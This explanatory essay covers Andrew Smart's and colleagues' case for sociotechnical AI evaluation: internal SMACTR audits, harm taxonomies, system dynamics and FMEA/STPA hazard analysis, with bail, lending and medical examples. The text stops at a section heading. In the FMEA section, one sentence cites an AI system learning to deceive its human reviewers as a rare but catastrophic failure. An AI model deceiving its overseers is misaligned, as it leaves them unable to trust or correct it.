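# Andrew Smart's case for sociotechnical rather than model-centric AI evaluation

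## Testing a model and evaluating the system around it

Andrew Smart is a research scientist at Google who studies the social effects of machine learning. Since 2020, he and various co-authors have argued that testing a trained model on its own is a poor guide to what it will do in the world. They criticise model-centric evaluation, the practice of judging an AI system by benchmark scores or fairness metrics. They would instead evaluate the model together with the organisations that build and use it, the setting it enters and the people it affects.

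Smart came to AI evaluation from safety engineering and the human sciences. Before joining Google, he worked at Twitter, Novartis and Honeywell Aerospace on data science, clinical research, medical device safety and human factors in aviation, according to *Andrew Smart*, a profile from MINT Lab, the research group where he is a doctoral candidate in philosophy. He has a master's degree in cognitive science from Lund University, worked on brain imaging of language at New York University, and has written two popular science books. His Google Research staff page, *Andrew Smart*, lists him in the company's Responsible AI Impact Lab.

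Nearly all of this work has several authors, so "Smart's view" is a reconstruction, and some papers are stronger evidence for it than others. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed SMACTR, a procedure for auditing a product inside the company before launch. A footnote credits Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Smart with equal contributions. Donald Martin Jr., Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Jill Kuhlberg, Smart and William Isaac (2020) developed a theory of the society around a model in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, published a taxonomy of the ways algorithmic systems hurt people; Smart is ninth of its eleven authors. He is first author of two later papers. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, trace some model outputs to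 social institutions outside the model, and Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, criticise how researchers try to fit AI to human values. Author order is a rough guide to who did what, so these two papers are the safest evidence of what Smart himself thinks.

### A risk score and the judge who reads it

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data, such as one that takes the facts of an arrest and returns a number. An AI system is the model plus the software that makes its output usable, such as the cut-off between "low" and "high" risk and the screen that displays the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to give different models the same test. The deployment context is the setting in which the system is used, including the users, their purpose and the decisions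 that depend on the output. A sociotechnical system is the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build it, use it or feel its effects. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sociotechnical" to Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, who coined it in 1951 while studying how workers interact with industrial technology.

Pretrial risk scores show why the difference between testing a model and evaluating the system around it matters. Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Developers can check the score against past cases, but the court's output is the judge's decision to release the defendant, set bail or hold them in jail.

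In New York City the score and the decision come apart visibly. The city's Release Assessment can recommend that a defendant go home on a promise to return. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) describes two validation studies, both of which found that the tool predicts court attendance; in the more recent one, 90% of the released defendants whom it had recommended for release came to every court date. By a model-centric standard the tool works. Yet judges did not follow it evenly. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, judges granted it to 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Suppose the tool had recommended release for exactly equal shares of Black and white defendants. At those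 rates, the releases that followed would still have been unequal. (The figures do not show that the tool caused the gap, which might have been wider without it.)

Algorithmic aids such as risk scores have so far had a modest effect at most on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions, according to the review *Man and Machine* (2026). In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied a large Texas county that introduced scores overnight. Release without a money bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which risk recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and algorithms alone did worse than the judge. In another American city, Victoria Angelova,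 Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that most judges failed to outperform the algorithm, as they report in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. These findings weaken the fear that scores will take over judges' decisions. Testing a tool's accuracy is still not enough, because the tool would get the same good result whether judges obeyed it, obeyed it selectively or ignored it.

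### The abstraction error

A year before the first of Smart's papers, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that ascribing fairness or justice to a tool by itself is a category error, which they call an "abstraction error". Computer science students learn to treat a component as a black box, described by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between the two. This makes software reusable, but Selbst and colleagues argue that it does not work for fairness and justice, because these are properties of social and legal systems such as courts and labour markets.

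Their argument depends on where an analyst draws the abstraction boundary, which separates what counts as part of the system from what the analysis leaves out. An engineer who asks only how well outputs match labels cannot even define fairness. If the boundary also includes the data, the engineer can ask whether the labels are skewed or whether one group suffers more errors than another. Most research on fair machine learning, they say, stopped there. A sociotechnical frame also includes the human decisions. For example, a developer might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage, provided the court uses the developer's risk thresholds. A judge who accepts only some recommendations in effect changes those thresholds, which weakens the guarantee. The guarantee may not hold at all if the judge departs from the tool in a biased pattern.

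Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from the error:

- modelling only part of the system in which fairness has to hold;
- moving a tool into a setting for which nobody designed it;
- taking a formula for the full meaning of a contested idea;
- overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it;
- assuming that the best solution must involve technology.

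The argument shows that a model test cannot be enough to reach a verdict on fairness, but such a test is still useful. In the judge example, an analyst needs the model's error rates as well as the judge's habits to work out what happens to defendants. The argument also doesn't apply unchanged to properties like accuracy, which a model can have on its own relative to a set of cases.

### Society as a complex adaptive system

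Martin and colleagues accept the diagnosis but complain that critics kept telling engineers to attend to "social context" without saying what it was. To describe it, they borrow the idea of a complex adaptive system, which has many interacting parts, each responding only to its own surroundings, and which reorganises itself as conditions change. Effects can arrive late, small causes can have large results, and nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts alone. The sociologist Walter Buckley had described society in these terms in 1968.

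They divide society into agents, precepts and artifacts. Agents are anything that can process information and act, such as a thermostat, a person or a corporation. Precepts are the internal rules that drive agents, and for people these include beliefs, values, stereotypes and mental models. Artifacts are the products of agents' behaviour, such as laws, buildings, datasets and machine learning systems. Precepts shape behaviour, behaviour produces artifacts, and exposure to artifacts reshapes precepts. In the bail case, officials commission a risk score because they believe judges misjudge risk. Judges who see the score in court every day may come to think differently about who is dangerous, and someone then trains the next score on records of their decisions.

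Among the precepts, Martin and colleagues care most about causal theories, meaning people's beliefs about what causes a problem. They hold that every such theory is incomplete, because each person sees only a local part of the system and because people reason poorly about feedback and delay. Even someone with all the facts could not work out the consequences in their head. A short companion paper, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), gives an example. The designers of a health-care tool used past spending as a proxy for medical need, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. Black Americans had poorer access to care and so had spent less at the same level of illness, and the tool passed them over.

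The remedy is collaborative causal theory formation, in which developers, customers and the people a product will affect state their causal theories openly, compare them and build a fuller one before anyone chooses variables or decides that machine learning is the right tool. The authors propose doing this through community based system dynamics, which builds on a method of diagramming and simulating feedback that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s. When Forrester applied system dynamics to cities, critics objected that he had built the assumptions of his own circle into his model and neglected those of city residents. Practitioners responded by involving other people in the modelling. The community based version also teaches participants to use the tools themselves. They begin by drawing a "reference mode", a graph of how things have gone and how they hope and fear things might go.

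If every causal theory is incomplete, so is one that a group assembles, and the group's members can share a blind spot. But the group's theory can still be less incomplete than one person's, since a patient who has gone without care because of the price is likely to know something about spending data that a product manager does not.

### One loop, and where to stop

The authors' worked example is lending. Let O be the number of borrowers, r the rate at which people receive loans, p the rate at which they pay them off and f the rate at which they default. Then

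O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) dt, with p = O × x / y,

where x is the probability of repayment and y the average loan term. With 1,000 borrowers and five-year loans, a group whose repayment probability is 0.8 pays off 160 loans a year, and a group at 0.6 pays off 120. Repayments raise a group's average credit score, a higher score brings more loans, and more loans bring more chances to repay. Defaults lower the score and shut the door.

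Martin and colleagues simulate 20 years for two such groups, with a change of policy at year 10. One policy halves the credit score needed for a loan. The number of borrowers rises sharply at once, and because their chance of repaying hasn't changed, defaults rise sharply too. Each default carries a heavy penalty, so the weaker group's average score falls, which reduces its access to further loans and widens the gap between the groups. The other policy gives people with low scores longer to repay. Defaults slow down, borrowers have more months to build a record, and both groups' scores rise, with the weaker group's rising most. The lender's profits are almost identical under the two policies, so evaluating them by profit would not have revealed these differences.

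This example is only an illustration. The authors chose the repayment probabilities in advance, and no community took part in building the model. An expert working alone could have found the same result, so the example supports simulating feedback much better than it supports participation. To support participation, the authors cite work on maternal health, food systems, mental health and alcohol abuse. They report no trial of the method on a machine learning product, and they concede that they do not know how a global company would carry it out at scale.

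The model also drops people once they default, though in reality they might turn to worse lenders or lose their homes. The boundary can always be drawn wider, so an evaluator with a deadline needs a rule for where to stop. Martin and colleagues take theirs from system dynamics, which is to model a problem rather than the whole system. The reference mode defines the problem, and the modeller includes whatever bears on it, whether or not data exist, because leaving out a factor for lack of data amounts to setting its effect at zero. Simulation can then test the boundary. If bringing defaulters back into the model reverses the ranking of the two policies, the boundary was too narrow. Selbst and colleagues make a more modest request, for at least one social element alongside the technical ones and a plain statement of what the analysis covers, because including everything would defeat the purpose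 of abstraction.

Both rules are workable, but neither is neutral, because somebody has to decide which problem matters (credit scores or financial well-being, for example), and simulation can't settle that. This is probably a stronger reason for involving affected people than the hope that they will complete the causal theory.

### What model tests do well

Tests of a model alone are easier to repeat and control than studies of a court or a hospital. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models. Developers could run the same evaluations on successive versions during training, to follow progress and compare the model with similar ones. Before deciding on release, DeepMind tested critical safety areas independently of the development team, using prompts the team could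 not see. When a test is repeated under fixed conditions, a large change in the score probably comes from the model. Researchers can't hold conditions fixed in a courthouse, as the Texas effect that faded in two months suggests.

The effects of a technology are clearest once it has spread, but by then it is hard to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A test during training gives rougher evidence of those effects, but it comes while the developer can still act on it.

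The DeepMind team also looks for emerging dangers such as help with making biological weapons, where the sociotechnical argument is somewhat weaker. Fairness at a bail hearing depends on the court, but a model that can give competent help with a pathogen has that ability in a tutoring app, a law office or a search engine. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot study every such setting first. Whether harm follows still depends on safeguards, on who has access and on what other resources they have, but evaluators need to test for the ability before they know where the model will be deployed.

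The same team acknowledges the gaps. Benchmarks become less reliable as their questions leak into training data. Most methods examine the technology in isolation, so they can establish that a model produces falsehoods but not whether users believe them. William Isaac, one of the senior authors, had already written the 2020 paper on societal context with Martin and Smart, so the two approaches do not come from separate groups of researchers.

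### Calls for a wider science of evaluation

Two papers from 2025 take up the case for broader evaluation. Smart did not co-write either, but Raji, Isaac and Margaret Mitchell, who had all written with him in 2020, co-wrote one of them, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). It cites a count by Rauh and colleagues, who found that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered any broader context. The count is three years old and may no longer hold, but the case for broader evaluation does not depend on it. For example, a benchmark can measure whether a model's statements are true, but researchers need experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes the false ones, and a study of the surrounding platforms to learn how far that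 misinformation spreads.

Schwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of its use. They credit benchmarks with driving progress on first-order effects but consider them nearly useless for second-order ones. They mainly propose field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks in a protected environment, with randomisation and blinding, while evaluators record both what the users do and what the system produces. Field tests can take place before release, which would partly answer the objection about timing, but they are slow and expensive. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no infrastructure for such tests exists, and that even feedback from thousands of people does not by itself show how a system affects employment or democracy.

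Both are research programmes, and neither demonstrates that wider evaluation catches harms that model tests miss. Weidinger and colleagues rely instead on precedent, mainly American car safety, where they cite an estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. The precedent is a good one, but it also lends some support to model testing, because a crash test examines the product in a laboratory, without a human driver. Crash tests earned their authority, though, because regulators kept revising them against what happened on real roads and, in Europe, expanded the idea of a safe car to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

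## The internal audit framework of 2020

By 2020, outside auditors had shown that some commercial AI products worked much worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, had tested facial analysis software that was already in use and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Outside auditors usually test a system after launch, when it may already have hurt people, and they can usually only send it inputs and look at the outputs. Companies often protect their training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets.

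Raji and colleagues, a group that included Gebru, wanted to make such checks earlier and with better access. In an internal audit, a dedicated team of employees examines a product during development. They can read design documents, question engineers and recommend that the company drop the product. They measure the product against the company's own AI principles, such as fairness or privacy. Ordinary quality assurance does not cover this, because an AI system can pass every engineering test and still break the principles its maker has published, just as a power plant can produce electricity reliably while it pollutes a river.

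Raji and colleagues chose company principles because no more formal or universal standard existed. Vaguer principles make the audit easier to pass, and they acknowledge that critics find company principles vague.

### What the framework borrows

The framework draws heavily on aviation and medical devices, Smart's former fields. The maker of a medical device has to state its intended use, which determines how strictly the design must be controlled. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. Raji and colleagues apply the idea to algorithms. The same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks, so an auditor can't rate a model's risk without knowing what it is for.

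Device makers also keep a design history file, which documents each stage of development and includes a hazard analysis that they update as new risks appear. The audit framework has an algorithmic version, from which someone could later reconstruct the key decisions. The framework also borrows from aerospace the idea of traceability, which means linking each requirement to its source and to the design. This is harder in machine learning, where engineers often can't say where a large dataset came from or what a model's weights mean. The framework's checklists and its use of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) are modeled on aerospace too. The checklists should ask engineers to describe what they did, since yes/no questions invite box-ticking. FMEA lists the ways a design could fail and scores each one.

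The history of financial auditing shows why auditors need access to the systems they examine. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". After a fraud scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems directly. An outside auditor who sees only an AI product's outputs is in much the same position as those 1950s auditors. Internal financial auditors, however, can typically see any record and talk to anyone in the company.

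The paper mentions two of the comparison's limits. AI developers change their products quickly and often, and they plan and document their work far less than aerospace and medical device companies do. Those companies also work under regulators, so their good safety records are not evidence that internal audits would work as well on their own.

### Five stages and two imaginary clients

SMACTR stands for Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An "artifact" here is simply a document that the audit needs or produces.

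| Stage | Who produces what | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of principles. Auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. | Which possible harms to investigate |
| Mapping | Auditors lead work on a map of the people involved, interviews with engineers and the start of an FMEA. | Which risks to test first |
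| Artifact Collection | The product team supplies model cards (on a model's intended use and performance) and datasheets (on its data). Auditors check that nothing is missing. | Whether the audit can proceed, and what to test |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail, then chart each risk by likelihood and severity. | How serious each risk is |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers draw up a plan to reduce the risks. Auditors write a summary report based on the design history file. | Whether to launch, change or abandon the product |

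Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

At the scoping stage, the booth looks almost harmless because the worst likely result is an excluded or dissatisfied customer, whereas an ineffective screening tool could contribute to a child's death or a family's separation.

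Mapping makes these risks more specific. The booth will fail more often for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, and for people from cultures with other norms about smiling. False alarms from the screening tool would overwhelm staff and might break up families that could have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

For artifact collection, the paper describes documents only for the booth. The model card warns against treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, a public set of about 200,000 face images that the consultancy uses to build its detector. The paper mistakenly reports the dataset as 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, reversing the figures in its source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019). The paper later suggests adding pictures of under-represented groups,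 so a team that relied on the printed figures would collect more light-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse.

The auditors test the smile detector with images designed to confuse it and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups. They test the screening tool with made-up user profiles, varying details that correlate with race or social class to see whether the model has learned biased associations. Both products also raise privacy concerns, because the smile detector handles images of faces and the screening tool handles data about children.

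Reflection leads to different outcomes for the booth and the screening tool. The consultancy can approve the booth after retraining the model on more varied faces, turning the smile trigger off by default, asking customers for permission on the screen and telling them how their pictures are stored. It may delay the screening tool while it considers whether the use is ethical and whether the team can reduce the risks, or it may cancel the tool.

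In the paper, the screening tool stalls because the stakes are high and the consultancy may be unable to manage them, even though the tool fails no test. No benchmark score would have shown either problem. But the paper sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so two careful audit teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

### How the setting enters the audit

The social impact assessment covers how a system might change people's health, rights, culture, community or political life, and how much the setting would worsen any harm. It informs the ethical review. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in that review. Developers may not notice their own assumptions, which people with other experiences are more likely to spot.

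The interviews with engineers are meant to show how their decisions interact. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the paper warns that decisions that each make sense locally can cause a failure in combination. One team might choose a dataset and another an architecture, with nobody able to see the combined effect. Auditors should also ask what the team's metrics leave out.

Raji and colleagues object that metrics can hide the choices behind them. A screening tool that flags more families will miss fewer abused children but will also put more innocent parents under suspicion, and an accuracy figure cannot settle how to trade one error against the other. They therefore say that metrics should not become ends in themselves, and they cite the "abstraction error" of treating fairness as a property of the technology alone. They still want auditors to use metrics, and they expect engineers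 to ask how close to equal a system's performance across groups has to be. They suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they do not propose any.

### Is failure inevitable?

Raji and colleagues base part of their case for constant vigilance on mathematics. They argue that small risks add up, and that if the sum of the probabilities of individual failures grows without bound, "the probability of catastrophe goes to one". They cite the Borel-Cantelli lemmas, two results in probability theory, and conclude that nobody can ever be satisfied with safety standards.

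With a constant risk, the arithmetic is striking. If each use of a product has a probability p of failing, and the uses are independent, then the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each use carries a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of the event happening at least once is about 63% after a million uses and about 95% after three million, and it keeps approaching 100% as use continues.

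The paper is less precise than the lemmas. Let pₙ be the chance of failure on the nth use. If the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite and the failures are independent, then with probability one infinitely many failures occur. If the sum is finite, then with probability one only finitely many occur, whether or not the failures are independent.

The paper leaves out the independence condition, without which the conclusion can be false. Suppose a product has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the factory with a flaw that makes it fail every time, and otherwise never fails. Each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the sum of these chances over endless uses is infinite, yet the chance of ever seeing a failure is still one in a million. AI products are somewhat like this, because every customer may be using the same model. If a booth misses one autistic customer's smile, it may well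 miss the next one's too. Shared causes like this make a failure-free record more likely than the formula implies, but they also make failures cluster and fall on the same people.

A falling failure rate changes the result too. Suppose people use a product a million times a year, and its one-in-a-million risk halves every year. The expected number of failures over all time is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the uses are independent, the product has about a 14% chance of never failing. If the rate fell too slowly, the sum would still be infinite, but a failure could take longer to occur than any product lasts.

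The practical advice still holds. Raji and colleagues say that disaster becomes inevitable *without* continuous work to reduce risk, and the lemmas show why the rate has to keep falling. The lemmas are a better argument for monitoring after launch than for an audit before it, because an audit can lower the starting risk, but the sum keeps growing for as long as people use the product.

### Insiders and outsiders

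Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of internal audits is that the auditors share an interest with the company they are auditing. They warn that an audit can turn into reputation management, and note that in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals internal auditing is only one of several checks. They also leave open which products a company should audit, so a company could complete all five stages for a photo booth and never audit the product that worries outsiders. They call their procedure "validated", but the only cases they present are the two invented ones.

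Critics of corporate AI ethics go further and see in-house programmes as tools for taming criticism and protecting a company's image. Others want outsiders to have more access. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite the argument that testing outputs is not enough and that outside auditors also need code, documentation and details of deployment. To show how rare such access is, they point to a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, which found only one that had inspected source code.

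Bekavac and Mayer conducted their own audit as outsiders with partial access. They examined X, the social media platform, which has voluntarily published much of the code that recommends posts, about 615,000 lines. They started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back through the code. They found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer compare their list of dead ends to what SMACTR's mapping and collection stages produce when the auditor can't talk to engineers or see undisclosed settings.

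The audit of X supports what Raji and colleagues said about the limits of outside audits. They reply to critics that internal audits complement external ones by producing documents that outsiders can use. But internal auditors report mainly to people inside the company, and none of the five stages requires the company to publish anything. Outsiders can therefore use the documents only if the company chooses to disclose them or a law requires it to. Raji soon turned to external audits in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how to design a system of third-party audits.

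### Ethics workers inside technology companies

An internal audit also needs a company that will act on the results. Smart returned to this problem with three Stanford researchers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). Sanna Ali interviewed 25 people for the study, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The team also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

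The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly but had little authority themselves, and three things got in their way. Companies put product launches first, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. Companies also rewarded work that improved their metrics, but the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on.

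As a result, much depended on personal diplomacy. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Those who objected loudly felt they were risking their careers, and many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. A director outside the ethics teams said that small teams could not keep auditing every product. The director also said that the company was well managed and so problems rarely surfaced, but academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

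Ali and colleagues call this "decoupling", meaning that a company's policies, its daily practice and the results diverge. A few interviewees described something closer to SMACTR, with compulsory impact assessments at the start of development and a committee to review sensitive uses. They usually approved of it. When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked the question that the 2020 paper had left open: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?"

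The study did not test SMACTR, and it can't show how common these problems are. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and those who agreed may have had unusual experiences. The study does identify something the framework takes for granted, which is that auditors can sometimes require a product team to write missing documents. Most of these ethics workers had to ask for favours. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors from outside the audited organisation had made recommendations that it did not carry out, although one such recommendation would be enough to count.

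### Audits in law and practice in 2026

Lawmakers have since begun to set rules for auditors. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which the laws define as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That is close to what a SMACTR audit covers, but these provisions govern who may audit and don't specify which products a company must have audited. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still in development.

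California, New York and Illinois also have laws on the most powerful models. These laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects third-party AI auditors to work like accounting firms. That differs from the lesson the 2020 paper took from finance, because an accounting firm reports on a company from outside.

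The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including those from their recommendation systems. It also gives approved researchers a right to non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer think this right could extend to source code, although the law does not mention code. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and sorting job applications, but lawmakers have postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026.

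No company appears to have published a SMACTR audit of its own product, though some may have done them privately. The closest published case comes from medicine. In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Liu, Glocker and colleagues adapted the five stages for hospitals and pointed to an audit of a model that finds hip fractures in X-rays. Its auditors had the model, test data and design documents. They considered what happens after the model reports a fracture, when the hospital admits the patient to an orthopaedic team and may order more scans. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the model could outperform highly trained specialists but was prone to unexpected and potentially harmful errors, and in one case it missed an extremely obvious fracture.

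Liu and colleagues also changed who does the auditing. A hospital can audit a model that it bought and cannot alter, then add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it. The audit then takes place where patients get hurt, and the conflict of interest is smaller because the hospital did not build the product. Liu and colleagues also think, unlike those who consider testing outputs insufficient, that an auditor who can run new cases through a model gets most of the benefit of seeing its code.

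The hip fracture audit is better evidence for SMACTR than the invented cases, because it found dangerous errors in a model with a good average score. But the auditors found the missed fracture by reviewing the model's mistakes one by one, which is a test of the model. They used their knowledge of the hospital to judge how much such a mistake would matter.

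## Naming harms and tracing hazards, 2022 to 2023

Auditors begin a SMACTR audit by deciding which possible harms to investigate, and they can easily overlook harms they have never come across. Shelby and colleagues offer a taxonomy of the harms that computing researchers had already described. They define harms as the bad experiences people have because of a system in use. Under that definition, a high error rate can cause harm but is not itself a harm.

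To build the list, they searched the Association for Computing Machinery's database and found 85 articles. They added 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of NGOs and professional bodies. They excluded 38 that were off topic or unavailable in full, which left 172. Two researchers read the sources and gave every new kind of harm a code. The team merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and sorted the rest into 20 sub-types in five classes.

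| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Outputs that reinforce the low standing of a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| Allocative | Unfair loss of opportunities, information or money | A recruitment tool ranks men's CVs above other people's |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups | Speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black speakers |
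| Interpersonal | Damage to relationships, privacy, well-being or control over one's life | A man tracks his former partner through her car's app |
| Societal | Large-scale damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda |

One system can cause harms in several classes. Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Research that Shelby and colleagues cite found a rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Suppose a developer tests the software on recordings in which Black speakers say 10% of the words and white speakers the rest. The overall rate is then

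0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.206,

which is close to the rate for white speakers and hides the gap.

Reporting the two rates separately would reveal the gap, so a better model test is part of the answer. It still would not show how the gap affects people, which can differ between settings even when the error rates are identical. Some users change how they talk so the software will recognize their speech, which is a quality-of-service harm. If an employer uses the software on video job applications, its mistakes may keep someone from getting a job, which is an allocative harm. If a court uses it to transcribe testimony, its mistakes may distort the trial record, which Shelby and colleagues class as a societal harm.

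The taxonomy has limits, most of which Shelby and colleagues acknowledge. They reviewed mainly academic writing in English, with a Western outlook, and left out the work of community campaigners, so the taxonomy could not include a harm that no researcher had written about. They worry that teams using it will stop imagining harms it does not list, and they warn against using it to add up a system's total harm. They did not test whether teams find more harms with the taxonomy than without it.

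The taxonomy has helped show what existing tests leave out. In *Measuring What Matters*, a follow-up without Smart, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) used the taxonomy's five classes to sort 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% assessed its output (some assessed both), and 25.4% assessed how users and outputs interact. None dealt with technology-facilitated violence, such as the stalking in the car example. Only about 27% came with a criterion for interpreting the result. The team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced. Their collection of papers ended in February 2024.

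### How FMEA ranks failures

A list of harms does not explain how a particular product might cause one. Safety engineers look for hazards, conditions that could lead to harm, to work this out. Smart and his co-authors adopted two of their methods, FMEA and STPA. The 2020 audit framework had already proposed FMEA for ethical risks, but only in outline.

An FMEA team lists everything a product has to do, or every step of a process, and asks how each item could fail. For each failure, the team describes the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10, then identifies the cause and scores how often the failure is likely to occur. It also considers how anyone would notice the failure and scores how hard it would be to detect, with 10 being the hardest. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

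Suppose a hospital uses speech recognition to turn doctors' dictation into patient notes. An invented FMEA might include these two rows:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "fifty" for "fifteen" in a dose | A patient may die of an overdose | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Drops words when doctors have certain accents | Those doctors spend an hour a day on corrections | 5 | 8 | 4 | 160 |

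The accent problem gets twice the priority of the error that could kill someone, partly because the multiplication treats a severity of 10 as exactly twice as bad as a 5, whereas the scale only puts effects in order. A team could add a rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needs action whatever its total. A variant of FMEA that ranks failures by severity and probability can also give rare disasters more weight. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that learns to deceive its human reviewers. This failure has a low probability but still ranks as extreme because the possible result is catastrophic.

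Putting severity first might also leave the doctors with accents waiting for years while the team deals with unlikely catastrophes, even though the taxonomy was meant to draw attention to harms like theirs. FMEA's scores don't show who is harmed, so the team has to record that separately.

### How STPA finds unsafe control

Analysts use FMEA to find ways a part or step can go wrong. STPA, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, is based on the observation that complex systems can cause accidents even when every part works as designed. Analysts using STPA first ask what the people involved value and could lose, and which system states could lead to those losses. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, organisation or piece of software) acts on a process and receives feedback about it.

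In the hospital, the doctor is a controller, and the process under control is the patient's record. The doctor's control action is to approve a note. The feedback is the text on the screen. The doctor also has a mental model of the process, which might be that the software garbles unusual names but gets numbers right.

The analysts next ask how each control action could be unsafe. The doctor might fail to approve a correct note, approve a wrong one, or approve a correct one too late. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) lists five parts of a full description of an unsafe control action: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the circumstances, and the hazard it leads to. For example, the doctor approves a note when it contains the wrong dose, so nurses work from a false record.

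Finally, the analysts look for reasons this could happen. Perhaps the screen shows "fifty" in the same plain type as everything else, and after months of accurate notes the doctor has started to skim. The software may be within its advertised error rate and the doctor may be following hospital procedure, so a search for broken parts could miss the problem. One possible safety requirement is that the software highlight every dose and make the doctor confirm it. Analysts using STPA draw feedback loops, as in community-based system dynamics, but they use them to look for someone who can prevent the harm.

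### Thirty practitioners react

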